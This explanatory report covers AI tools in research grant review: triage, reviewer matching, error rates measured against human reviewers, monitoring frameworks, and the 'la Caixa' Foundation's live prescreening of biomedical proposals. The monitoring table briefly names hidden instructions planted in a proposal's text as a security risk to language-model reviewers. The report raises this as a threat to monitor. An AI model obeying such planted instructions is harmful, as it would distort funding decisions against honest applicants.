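# Monitoring AI decision support in grant and funding review after deployment

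## What do AI systems do in grant review, and what does monitoring them mean?

Scientists get much of their research money through competitions. They submit proposals, the funder asks experts to judge them, and the highest-rated proposals receive grants. AI decision support in grant review is software that sorts, scores, summarises or matches those proposals, or checks grants already running, and passes its output to the people who decide. Some tools are classifiers, which learn from past examples to put texts into categories. Newer tools use large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Monitoring means measuring how well such software works once a funder has begun to rely on it.

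*Leaps and Boundaries* (2022), an expert panel report from the Council of Canadian Academies, describes a range of possible uses for AI in grant review. The most modest is screening applications for eligibility, formatting and plagiarism. More ambitious uses include assigning reviewers and predicting a project's impact, and the most ambitious are informing or even making the final award decision. Four years later, most funders keep to the more modest uses, though at least one foundation already uses AI for triage, which means sorting applications before expert review so that some drop out without a full assessment.

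### The stages of a funding round

That foundation is the ”la Caixa” Foundation in Barcelona, whose annual Health Research Call funds biomedical projects in Spain and Portugal. In each round, the foundation first checks the form of each application for eligibility (the language, the documents, the type of organisation) and then its content, meaning whether the proposal is ready for evaluation. Triage happens in the content check. Carbonell Cortés, Rondelli and López-Verdeguer, who described the pilot with colleagues in the journal *Data & Policy*, wrote that its purpose was to detect immature proposals before peer review and suggest removing them. Each suggestion is called a flag, and a person may accept or reject it. According to the ”la Caixa” Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026), 78 of the 800 proposals in the 2026 round were removed at this stage after the AI flagged them and two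 evaluators confirmed the flag.

Ordinary checks of form can remove just as many proposals. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for a sister competition, the HealthCare Research Call, reports that 94 of 579 proposals failed on form alone. But anyone can verify that a document is missing, whereas calling a proposal immature is a judgement about the science.

The next stage is expert review, which starts with matching reviewers to proposals. The ”la Caixa” Foundation's guidelines for the 2026 HealthCare call describe the steps. The project office scrapes data to update the scientific profiles of possible reviewers, compares the profiles with the applicant's keywords, and looks for the most suitable group of three. Each reviewer scores the proposal from 1 to 8. The office then normalises the scores and weights each one by how well the reviewer's keywords match the proposal's. If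 the scores diverge enough to affect the shortlist, a fourth reviewer reads the proposal. A matching error can therefore send a proposal to the wrong expert and also change how much each expert's score counts in the ranking. Funders tend to classify matching as administration, which seems fair for choosing reviewers but less so for weighting their scores.

The same call uses two smaller tools later in the process. One checks a reviewer's report for errors and inconsistencies when the reviewer submits it, and the reviewer may ignore what it flags. The other helps compile the selection committees' comments into feedback for applicants. People still choose the winners. In the Health Research Call, the 18 best-scoring proposals in each of five fields go to interview, and expert committees then decide which projects to fund. They chose 32 in 2026.

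Software can also track a grant after the award. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), covers two such cases: the Novo Nordisk Foundation's use of AI to identify research outputs, and the Research Council of Norway's work on the societal impact of research. Similar software can check whether a grant holder is meeting the terms of the award, and an error there could cost a project money it already has.

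### The rise in applications

Rising application numbers are pushing funders to adopt AI. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* uses application counts from twelve funders in six countries and reports a rise of 17% from 2022 to 2024 and of 57% from 2022 to 2025. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The overall totals imply a rise of about 34% between 2024 and 2025, so most of the increase came in that year.

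The applications also look better than they used to. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that, in the same data, the share that fell short of the quality threshold for further consideration dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think that generative AI has played a significant part, but concede that nobody can yet determine whether or how it caused the changes.

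Generative AI can hardly be the whole cause of the pressure on grant review. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, applications grew by more than 80% and the number of grants halved over seven years that began well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. This cut the average applicant's chance of success by more than 70%. The medical charity Wellcome also calls the pressure on its process unsustainable in *Rethinking the future of research funding*.

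AI triage is only one way to handle rising application numbers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) limits each principal investigator to six applications a calendar year, partly because applicants are generating more of them with AI tools. Wellcome is changing how and when people can apply.

### Who uses AI, who tests it and who forbids it

In March 2026 DORA, the organisation behind the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, brought together more than 40 representatives of research funders to discuss their use of AI. Many of the funders were still piloting it. Most prohibited AI in scientific triage, while several used it to match applications with assessors, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does in another of the handbook's cases. Live triage like ”la Caixa”'s is therefore an exception.

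In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to its assessment process. One is a retrospective trial that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. Another, which is easy to confuse with the AI trial, tests triage by UKRI's own staff, including outright rejection at the desk.

The Estonian Research Council has started on something similar. Its director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, told the public broadcaster that the council is comparing AI assessments of already evaluated projects with the experts' earlier verdicts, as a trial run for an experiment. In ERR News' *Prorector* she said that the council chose large language models, which it runs in closed environments, because systems developed specifically for Estonia had performed considerably worse. Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, objected that the council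 had not told researchers in its letter what task AI would perform or what criteria would be used to judge the results. She also warned that applicants may start to write for the algorithm. Tõnnisson replied that the experiment should answer such questions and that she hoped for first conclusions before Christmas. She told ERR's *Prorektor* that the council had not decided anything yet.

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) already uses language models on live submissions. According to its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, the models help to organise, summarise and surface key information from "solution summaries", the short documents that applicants to its IGoR research programme must send before a full proposal. Human experts remain responsible for every evaluation and decision. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* announces the same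 arrangement for a programme on cardiovascular care. Like triage, this use of AI can affect which applicants proceed, because ARPA-H responds to each IGoR summary by encouraging or discouraging a full proposal, and strongly recommends that only encouraged applicants submit one. If a model's digest omits a submission's strongest point, ARPA-H might discourage a proposal it would otherwise have encouraged, and there would be no flag on file for anyone to check later.

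Two American examples concern grants more broadly. The Employment and Training Administration of the US Department of Labor has a tool that reviews grant documents for anomalies, delays and compliance issues. It also produces quarterly performance reports that can be compared with the original award requirements. A document obtained by FedScoop and reported in its article *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* describes all the tool's findings as advisory. The article also covers a plan at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, for a tool that could flag grants out of line with the administration's priorities. OMB's director, Russell Vought, told a House subcommittee that agencies would use the technology together with OMB and that their officials would still make the determination. He did not think the government had awarded a contract yet. Unlike a missed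 report deadline, which is a matter of record, alignment with a political agenda is open to argument, so the second tool would raise a different problem from the first.

Several funders forbid or restrict AI in assessment, and their rules have changed over time. NIH still bans peer reviewers from using generative AI. It set out the ban in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) and restated it in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) and again in May 2026. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC, 2023) told reviewers not to enter any part of an application into an AI system, but it loosened its position on 28 April 2026. In its *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026), NHMRC accepts that the tools can help researchers and reviewers with practical tasks such as drafting, summarising and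 improving clarity, but leaves judgement and decisions to people. The Australian Research Council (ARC) updated its policy the same day. A joint statement (ARC and NHMRC, 2026) presented the two policies as one approach, but the details differ. ARC (2026) allows assessors to use generative AI only for the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of drafts they have written.

These rules bind reviewers but cover little of what the funder itself may run, so a ban on reviewers using generative AI is weak evidence that a funder's process is free of AI. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* forbids assessors from using generative AI to understand, summarise or evaluate an application, which is close to what UKRI's own trial will have AI do. The ”la Caixa” Foundation bars its HealthCare evaluators from writing comments with AI, apart from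 translation and grammar, while its own software matches proposals to reviewers and checks their reports. One reason for the difference is that the funders at DORA's meetings worried mainly about confidential text leaving their control, and a funder can keep its own system in a closed environment. The charity Heart Research UK is unusual in covering both reviewers and itself. It bars reviewers from using generative AI on applications and declares that it does not use the technology for grant decisions.

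### False negatives, false positives and recall

Suppose 100 applications arrive and the full process, with expert reviewers and a panel, would advance 20 of them. A triage system removes 10 before review.

| | Full process would advance | Full process would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System keeps | 18 | 72 (false positives) | 90 |
| System removes | 2 (false negatives) | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

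A false negative is an application that the system would remove but the full process would have advanced or funded. A false positive is one that the system lets through but the full process rejects. (Some papers treat a flag for removal as the "positive" result, which swaps the two names.) Recall is the share of applications worth keeping that the system keeps, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The elusion rate is the share of removed applications that should have stayed, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Both figures describe the same two mistakes, but a funder that publishes only its recall will look much better than one that publishes only its elusion rate.

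Plain accuracy is close to useless here. The system agrees with the full process on only 26 of the 100 applications, but almost all the disagreements are weak proposals that it passed on to reviewers, as a cautious triage should. Each of the 72 false positives gets the reviews it would have received anyway (at least three in the Health Research Call), and the experts can still reject it. A false negative ends the application, and no later stage will correct the mistake.

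An applicant's loss can extend beyond one round. The ”la Caixa” Foundation (2026) bars researchers whose proposals fail the content check from leading a proposal in the next edition. The funder's loss is smaller and harder to see. Its budget is fixed, so the grant goes to another project, and the funder loses the difference in quality between the two. That difference may be slight where success rates are low and many proposals are nearly as good as the winners. The two errors are most unequal for the applicant, and somewhat less unequal if reviewers are so overloaded that every extra proposal reduces the care they give to the rest.

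RoRI's quality figures also matter here. If 20 of every 100 applications fall below the threshold, a system that removes 10 could in principle be right every time. If only 5 fall below it, at least 5 of the 10 removals must be wrong by that standard. A triage system that a funder tuned on applications from 2018 would face this problem in 2025 even if its code had not changed.

All these numbers are measured against the full process's decision, which is a human score or panel verdict and has errors of its own.

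### What counts as monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful general definition of monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, and it draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It defines post-deployment monitoring as any type of measurement, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection, made after someone puts an AI system into "at least partial working operation". The measurement may be continuous. Rao, Keller and colleagues limit the scope to the system and the components that interact with it directly, and mainly have generative AI in mind.

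NIST divides the work into six categories, which it wrote for AI in general. The examples on the right apply them to grant triage.

| Category | Question | Example in grant triage |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Recall and elusion rate in each round |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Whether every application went through the system complete |
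| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Override rate: the share of flags that human checkers reject |
| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | Hidden instructions to a language model in a proposal's text |
| Compliance | Does it meet laws and directives? | Confidentiality and equal treatment of applicants |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether researchers drop unusual ideas to suit the system |

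Only the first of these categories directly covers whether the removals were right, so a funder could do well on the other five and still turn away good science. Human factors matter almost as much wherever people confirm the flags. They came up proportionally more often among workshop participants than in the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that they may be relatively underexplored.

Testing before launch covers less than monitoring afterwards. A retrospective trial is convenient because every past application went through the full process and so has a human decision. But according to the NIST report, such controlled tests fall short because they cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use and because AI systems may give different outputs for the same input. In grant review, applicants also change what they write, and checkers may treat a flag differently when they know it will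 end a real application.

A one-off audit examines the live system on a single date. NIST's wording is broad enough to include it, since any measurement after deployment qualifies. For a funder, monitoring differs in practice because it repeats the same measurements in every round, so that this year's figure can be compared with earlier ones, and assigns someone to act when the figure changes. One workshop participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. Audits of funding competitions go out of date quickly. Under the ”la Caixa” Foundation's current rules, for instance, applicants cannot lead a proposal if their project scored below 5.50 out of 8 in the previous edition's peer review. That threshold rises to 6.00 for the edition after the 2027 call. The stricter rule will change who applies, so an elusion rate from 2026 may not hold for the new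 applicant pool.

The UKRI and Estonian exercises are pre-deployment tests under NIST's definition. The “la Caixa” triage and the Labor Department's tool have been deployed, and so have the ARPA-H pilots, because a pilot on live submissions is already in partial operation. ARPA-H says in its two public statements that human experts make every decision, but it gives no measure in either of how often the models' summaries omit something that mattered.

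## How often are AI recommendations on proposals wrong?

To count a system's errors, a funder has to know the correct decisions, and grant review has no definitive record of them. Experts often disagree about the same proposal. Project results can't fill the gap, because rejected projects produce none. Funded projects do, but Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, argue that judging proposals by their outcomes would be unfair to reasonable ideas that failed through bad luck, such as a vaccine with unexpected side effects. Most tests therefore use the human score or verdict as the reference.

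Human reviewers often disagree widely about proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites studies of American and European funders in which the correlation between two reviewers often fell between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 would mean they ranked the proposals in the same order and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The Croatian Science Foundation asks reviewers whose scores diverge to reconcile them, but its appeals committee found that the averages sometimes still differed by six or more points afterwards, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. The committee also had grounds to suspect that some reviewers had used AI tools to write their reports. If they did, some of the human reviews used as a reference for judging AI recommendations were themselves partly produced by AI.

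Noise of this kind limits how closely any system can match reviewers' scores. Suppose each score combines a judgement that all reviewers share with an individual error, and that these errors are independent. If two reviewers correlate at r, each correlates with the shared judgement at √r, and the average of k reviewers correlates with it at √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)). Thelwall and colleagues found an r of 0.24 among British reviewers. A system that reproduced the shared judgement exactly would then correlate at only 0.49 with a single reviewer and 0.70 with the average of three. So a correlation well below 1 does not prove that a system is bad. But the best AI result on the same British applications was 0.26, which is also well below 0.70.

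### Agreement with reviewers and panels

That result comes from the largest of the tests. Thelwall and colleagues used 2,267 applications to four open calls from 2023, two each from two UKRI councils, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, all open-weight models that a funder can download and run on its own machines. The prompts included the councils' assessment criteria. A language model may score the same text differently each time, so the researchers paired a long and a short set of instructions with each of five wordings of the request and averaged the ten scores. DeepSeek and Qwen, which ran slowly, received only the long instructions.

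The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, agreed most closely with the experts. These are its average rank correlations over the four calls, next to the agreement among the experts.

| | Initial reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| AI and the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| AI and one human | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One human and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model does somewhat worse than an extra human reviewer when each is compared with a single reviewer's score (0.19 against 0.24). The model's 0.26 is not comparable with the 0.24 because it measures agreement with an average of several reviewers, which contains less noise than one reviewer's score and is therefore easier to agree with. Dividing 0.19 and 0.24 by 0.49 to allow for the noise gives an estimated correlation with the reviewers' shared judgement of about 0.38 for the model and 0.49 for a person.

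The model did clearly worse when compared with panels. Panel members agreed with one another far more than the model agreed with them, and in one ESRC call the model's correlations with the first two sets of panel scores were 0.00 and 0.02. Part of the panel's agreement may come from the reviewers' reports, which panel members receive before they score and the model did not have. Panel members also score only shortlisted proposals, which are harder to rank because they are all fairly good.

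Gemma's raw scores were not much use. In each call, they averaged between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.35, while the reviewers' scores averaged between 4.1 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of just over 0.8. Because Gemma's scores were so close together, a slight shift in its scoring could move many proposals across a fixed cut-off. Thelwall and colleagues therefore looked only at rankings and did not calculate recall.

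They did convert the rankings into choices between two proposals. The model would pick the one that reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Triage removes the bottom of a list instead, but a rough conversion is still possible. The following estimates are for 100 applications, where the top 20 are those with the highest average reviewer scores. They assume that the AI's scores and the reviewers' scores both follow bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.26. If the AI removed its 10 lowest-scoring applications, it would remove about one of the reviewers' top 20, while a random draw would remove two. If it removed 50, it would remove about seven of the top 20, and recall (the share of the top 20 that is kept) would drop from around 96% to 65%. A second group of three reviewers who cut the list in half would also remove about four of the first group's top 20.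 On these assumptions, a weak ranking does limited damage when a funder removes only a few applications, but a lot when it removes half.

The test may understate what the models can do. Thelwall and colleagues consider their correlations conservative because they received only the vision and approach sections of each application, while the prompts also asked about the team, budget, ethics and data management.

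The Swedish evidence makes me-too confidence in longer inputs unwise, though.

 

Sandström and Thelwall tested six models on 142 postdoctoral fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994. Swedish law makes these applications public. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with a correlation of 0.33 when it read only the title and summary and 0.24 when it read the full text. The full text may therefore add little, and Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores "pattern-based guesses" rather than evaluations. The average correlation over all models was 0.22. Twenty-six applications had scores from two panels, and those scores correlated at 0.62, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

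The models also agreed with one another (0.34) more than with the experts (0.22). A funder that uses one model to check another should expect them to share some mistakes. The Swedish and British studies share an author, a method and a best model, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other.

### Keeping or removing a proposal

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct count of wrong decisions, which correlations do not. The study used 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. A screening committee had sent 323 of them on to peer review and rejected the other 636. Two automated systems then sorted the same proposals by how well their objectives fitted the call. One used a language model, and the other used keyword rules based on lists of terms that reflected the programme's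 preference for policy-oriented over technology-oriented research.

| | Committee selected | Committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model kept | 148 | 96 |
| Language model removed | 175 | 540 |
| Keyword rules kept | 255 | 115 |
| Keyword rules removed | 68 | 521 |

The language model kept 45.8% of the proposals that the committee wanted to keep (its recall), against 78.9% for the keyword rules. These false negatives made up about a quarter of the proposals the model removed. Its accuracy was 72%, only six percentage points higher than a rule rejecting every proposal would have scored.

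The keyword rules kept more proposals (370 against 244), and a more lenient system nearly always has higher recall. But leniency cannot explain the whole gap in recall, because the committee had also selected a larger share of the proposals the rules kept (69% against 61%).

Still, this is poor evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model. They also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and their tables do not separate the errors of these rules from those of the model. People curated the keywords by hand for this programme, and the study does not describe testing the finished lists on held-back proposals, so the lists may fit these 959 proposals better than next year's. The committee's decisions, which served as the reference, were about which proposals to send to peer review, not which to fund,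 so some of the 175 would have failed later anyway.

The study does show that a language model can do much worse than a method simple enough for staff to inspect line by line. A funder can easily run the same comparison on its own past applications before adopting a model.

### Missed faults and uneven accuracy between fields

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) made up for the lack of known correct answers by planting faults in proposals. They altered six real EPSRC computer science proposals in 42 ways, for example by inflating a budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanations of acronyms. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, then reviewed the altered versions in three ways. It read the whole proposal in one pass, worked section by section, or played a "council" of five personas, such as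 a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. Three other language models judged whether each review had criticised the planted fault. Two of the three judges agreed perfectly with a human annotator on a sample of 50.

The reviews caught 21% of the faults overall. The table gives detection rates calculated from the published counts, with a partial mention counted as half.

| Type of fault | One pass | Section by section | Council | All three |
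|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the call | 36% | 53% | 32% | 41% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% | 15% |
| Competency of the team | 9% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% | 7% |

The best row, for alignment faults, is also the least informative, because Thorne and colleagues planted those faults in the funder's call document and not in the proposals. They suspect that the model had seen many such documents in training and detected departures from the usual form. The model did worst on unclear writing, which it hardly ever flagged. Language models are good at guessing what an unexplained abbreviation means, which helps in most tasks but not when the task is to point out that the applicant didn't explain it.

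No human reviewers took the same test, so nobody knows whether 21% is low by human standards. A missed fault also tends to produce a false positive, which is the less harmful error. For triage, the unstable scores are more worrying. Thorne and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals rather than differences between repeated runs on the same text. The share was 14% for one pass, 11% for the council and 50% for the section-by-section arrangement. Working by section also lowered the scores by about 1.2 points on a six-point scale. An application near a cut-off could therefore pass or fail because of how the funder set up the software or which run it used. The study covered six proposals from one university, which is enough to show that the problem can occur but too few to give precise rates.

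Accuracy can also vary between disciplines within one system. The Swiss National Science Foundation's tool for matching reviewers to proposals compares the text of a proposal with the titles and abstracts of each reviewer's publications. *Funding by Algorithm* reports that, with the best language model, the tool's top five choices overlapped with people's choices 92% of the time in the life sciences, 88% in mathematics, natural sciences and technology, and 68% in the social sciences and humanities. Researchers in the last group publish more books, which bibliographic databases often leave out, and write more in languages other than English.

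A better model did not close the gap. Simple word counts had already achieved 81% in the life sciences and 67% in the social sciences and humanities, so the upgrade added eleven points for one group and one point for the other. The foundation's scientific officers check the matches, but they have more to correct in some fields than in others. A single accuracy figure for the whole foundation would hide this difference. The difference is smaller in the British scores, where the model agreed slightly less with ESRC reviewers than with EPSRC ones. But the ESRC reviewers also agreed less with one another, so the model's lower agreement may be due to inconsistency in the reviewers' scores.

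### The favourable results

The most encouraging figures come from tasks where someone can look up the answer. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* the systems they built around OpenAI's GPT-4o for two live schemes in Portugal. One scheme reimburses citizens for energy-saving home improvements and received about 80,000 applications, each with about eleven documents. The software compares the invoices and certificates with the form and marks each item as matching or needing a manual check.

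In a test on 200 applications, the AI system was accurate on 88% of roughly 7,000 fields. This is about four errors per application, but Marques and colleagues report that most were minor or easy to spot, and that the system rarely missed a real discrepancy. Reviewers became about 20% more productive. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Better decisions may explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

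The other Portuguese scheme helps small companies expand abroad, and assessing its applications takes more judgement. GPT-4o classified the companies' planned activities as marketing or organisational in 764 past applications. It agreed with reviewers about 70% of the time, and more often with the applicants' own labels. A system that leans towards the applicant's description will tend to miss errors rather than reject good applications, but that makes it of little use as a check.

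Marques and colleagues also compared the system's summaries of applications with the reviewers' summaries. Similarity was 0.77 for 50 past applications, which reviewers had summarised without AI, and 0.99 for 11 current ones, where reviewers had the AI's summary in front of them. They take the increase as a sign that the tool helps reviewers to standardise their work, but a similarity of 0.99 would also be expected if reviewers mostly kept the AI's text. Reviewers' agreement with the AI's output doesn't measure its accuracy when they can see that output while doing their own review.

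Two groups report good results from using AI to judge merit, and both had it compare proposals in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system of several AI agents that wrote background analyses of each proposal and then made more than a thousand pairwise comparisons. In a backtest on over 200 applications from four years, the system matched the organisation's generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that the organisation eventually funded. Ranking a whole pool cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

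If anything, the backtest favoured the humans, because a proposal that the generalists had dropped could hardly go on to win funding. However, agents searching for background on a past proposal might find news of its award, and Stanford Impact Labs does not describe a safeguard against this. It also does not report error counts or name the model. In the 2025–26 cycle, it ran the AI alongside its normal process but showed the reports to decision-makers before they settled the shortlist. The reports informed decisions on marginal proposals, so this was not a shadow run. Stanford Impact Labs acknowledges that the AI might change the shortlist more in certain fields or for certain methods, and that the organisation cannot yet tell whether such changes are bias or improvement.

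In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank proposals for time on three instruments at a neutron source in Tennessee. The model compared every pair of proposals in each of the past 20 cycles, and a standard formula turned the wins and losses into a ranking. Correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and clustered around 0.6, far above the British and Swedish results.

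Some of that agreement is artificial. Ding and colleagues used the AI's ranking to order proposals that humans had scored equally, and used the human scores to break ties in the AI's ranking. Both steps make the two rankings more similar. The researchers also report correlations of at least 0.5 after removing the 10% of proposals on which the AI and the humans disagreed most, which is bound to raise the correlations.

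Ding and colleagues also tested which ranking better predicted publications. On one instrument, the AI scored 0.481 and the humans 0.474. An arbitrary order would average about 0.5 on this measure, so neither ranking predicted much, although the AI did no worse than the reviewers. The comparison covers only accepted proposals, since the others never got their experiments.

*Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* describes a much smaller test at the University of California, San Francisco, in which a language model and human reviewers agreed on 23 of 27 proposals at an early check. With so few proposals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

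In the Portuguese, Stanford and neutron-source tests, the people who built the system also assessed it. That is normal at this stage, but it is a reason to give more weight to published counts than to a claim that the AI was "on par". The results also depend heavily on the task. Checking an invoice against a form is much easier than predicting what three scientists will think of an idea. None of these figures applies directly to the ”la Caixa” Foundation, whose classifiers learned from its own past decisions.

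### Older models and newer tests

Most of the named models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o came out in 2024. Gemma 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B all date from 2025, and the researchers ran versions that were modest in size or built for speed. AI companies now sell models several generations newer and far more capable on most tasks, so these error rates may be higher than a funder would see with the best system available today.

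It is hard to say how much too pessimistic these results are. In the British test, the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which reason step by step before answering, did worse than Gemma, which does not. In the Swedish test, a DeepSeek model with more than twice as many parameters as a smaller one did barely better when both read titles and summaries. Greater general ability may not reliably bring closer agreement with reviewers, particularly when reviewers agree so little with each other. Funders that keep applications in closed environments also have to choose among open-weight models, as Thelwall and colleagues did, though these have improved too.

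The newest comparison of AI and human reviewing, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), concerns scholarly papers. It pairs reviews from a service that pays academics to comment on drafts with a recent AI model's reviews of the same papers. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, the test covered 134 human reviews of 124 papers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the AI reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better every time. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases.

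If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 judgements out of 30. The result measures how good a review is to read and use, but a well-argued review can still recommend the wrong decision. Earlier comparisons on journal manuscripts had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They cite another on 40 manuscripts, in which editors mostly rated the AI reviews higher.

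No published test on grant applications appears to both use a current-generation model and report its wrong removals. UKRI's planned retrospective trial could fill this gap if it does both.

A UKRI-funded cybersecurity call may provide more data sooner. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that AI had removed half of the applications before any person read them. If that system agreed with reviewers only as well as Gemma did in the British test, it would have removed about a third of the proposals that reviewers would place in the top fifth. After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). If CRANE publishes how many of the AI's rejections its assessors overturn, other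 funders will have a count of wrong removals from a live call in which nobody had checked the AI's rejections first.

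## What happened when a foundation put AI screening into live use?

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest published account of AI triage in a live grant call. It describes a trial in 2022 and the first live use in 2023 for the ”la Caixa” Foundation's Health Research Call. The team works for the foundation and two of its contractors, so the article isn't an independent evaluation, but it includes the cases that went wrong.

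The foundation funds only about one application in twenty. According to *Funding by Algorithm*, the foundation thought it was wasteful to have three experts read proposals that were easy to reject. It pays its reviewers, but its main aim was to reduce their workload, not to save money.

### How the screening works

The system consists of three classifiers, all language models that specialise in biomedical text: BioLinkBERT, BioELECTRA, and a second version of BioLinkBERT with extra trainable layers. The developers trained them on the full scientific text of proposals from earlier calls and their peer-review scores, which they divided into three classes. For the 2023 call, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 out of 8, and the top class covered scores above 6.19.

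The system flags a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues chose this rule to minimize unfair rejections. However, two of the models are variants of the same one and probably share some mistakes, so agreement among all three offers less protection than it would if the models were unrelated.

The models' input excludes personal data and the sections on the team's background. This keeps names and reputations out of the prediction, but it also omits information about the project leader and team, who count for 25% of the evaluation under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2023. The models might therefore flag a poorly written plan from an excellent team, even if reviewers would have given the proposal a decent score.

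Two "eligibility reviewers" then read each flagged proposal. They have served on the call's selection committees and know what kind of project usually wins. If either has a reasonable doubt about the flag, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest. The developers also designed charts to show which sections of a proposal raise or lower its result. To make them, the software scores each section alone and then the full text without that section. A chart can show that the work plan counted against a proposal, but not what was wrong with the plan. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider this lack of explanation the system's major limitation.

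### The 2022 shadow run

The foundation first tried the system in a shadow run that affected no decisions. All 546 eligible proposals went to peer review as usual. The models unanimously flagged 116 of them, and the eligibility reviewers chose to keep 30 of those. The foundation would have removed the other 86. After the call, the team compared these choices with the actual results.

One of the 86 had won a grant. All three models had put it in the bottom class, and two reviewers had agreed to discard it. The peer reviewers had been divided because some considered its likely impact too local, but it had still reached the interviews.

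*Funding by Algorithm* describes one funded project in 86 as a high level of accuracy, but at a success rate of 5%, 86 proposals drawn at random would include only about four winners. The interview stage gives a better test because more proposals reach it, around 80 in a typical year. A random 116 proposals would include about 17 of those, while the article mentions only one flagged proposal that got that far. The models could therefore pick out proposals that peer reviewers would score poorly.

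Human reviewers made the second miss. Besides the 116, the eligibility reviewers read 100 proposals that only one or two of the models had flagged and 13 that none had flagged, and they knew the set was mixed. Two reviewers decided to discard one of the 13, which also went on to win a grant. In live use this proposal would have been safe, because reviewers see only what the models flag. But the case is a warning against relying too heavily on the human check, since both reviewers read a fundable proposal and neither had enough doubt about discarding it to save it. Thirteen proposals are too few to estimate how often this happens.

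The descriptions of both missed projects differed greatly from those that normally succeed in the call. The models assess a proposal by its resemblance to earlier ones, and the foundation picks eligibility reviewers who know the earlier winners, so the models and the reviewers may well miss the same kinds of proposal. This is a problem for a competition whose rules encourage "unconventional approaches to health problems".

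### The 2023 live call

In 2023 the foundation acted on the flags for the first time. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. Reviewers overruled the flags on 35, and the foundation removed the other 63. The table compares the two years and shows what happened to each group.

| | 2022 shadow run | 2023 live call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 (21%) | 98 (20%) |
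| Rescued by reviewers | 30; none reached the interviews | 35; one reached the interviews but won no grant |
| Flag confirmed by both reviewers | 86; one won a grant | 63; outcome unknown |
| Flagged by one or two models | 100; results not given separately | Number not given; one reached the interviews but won no grant |

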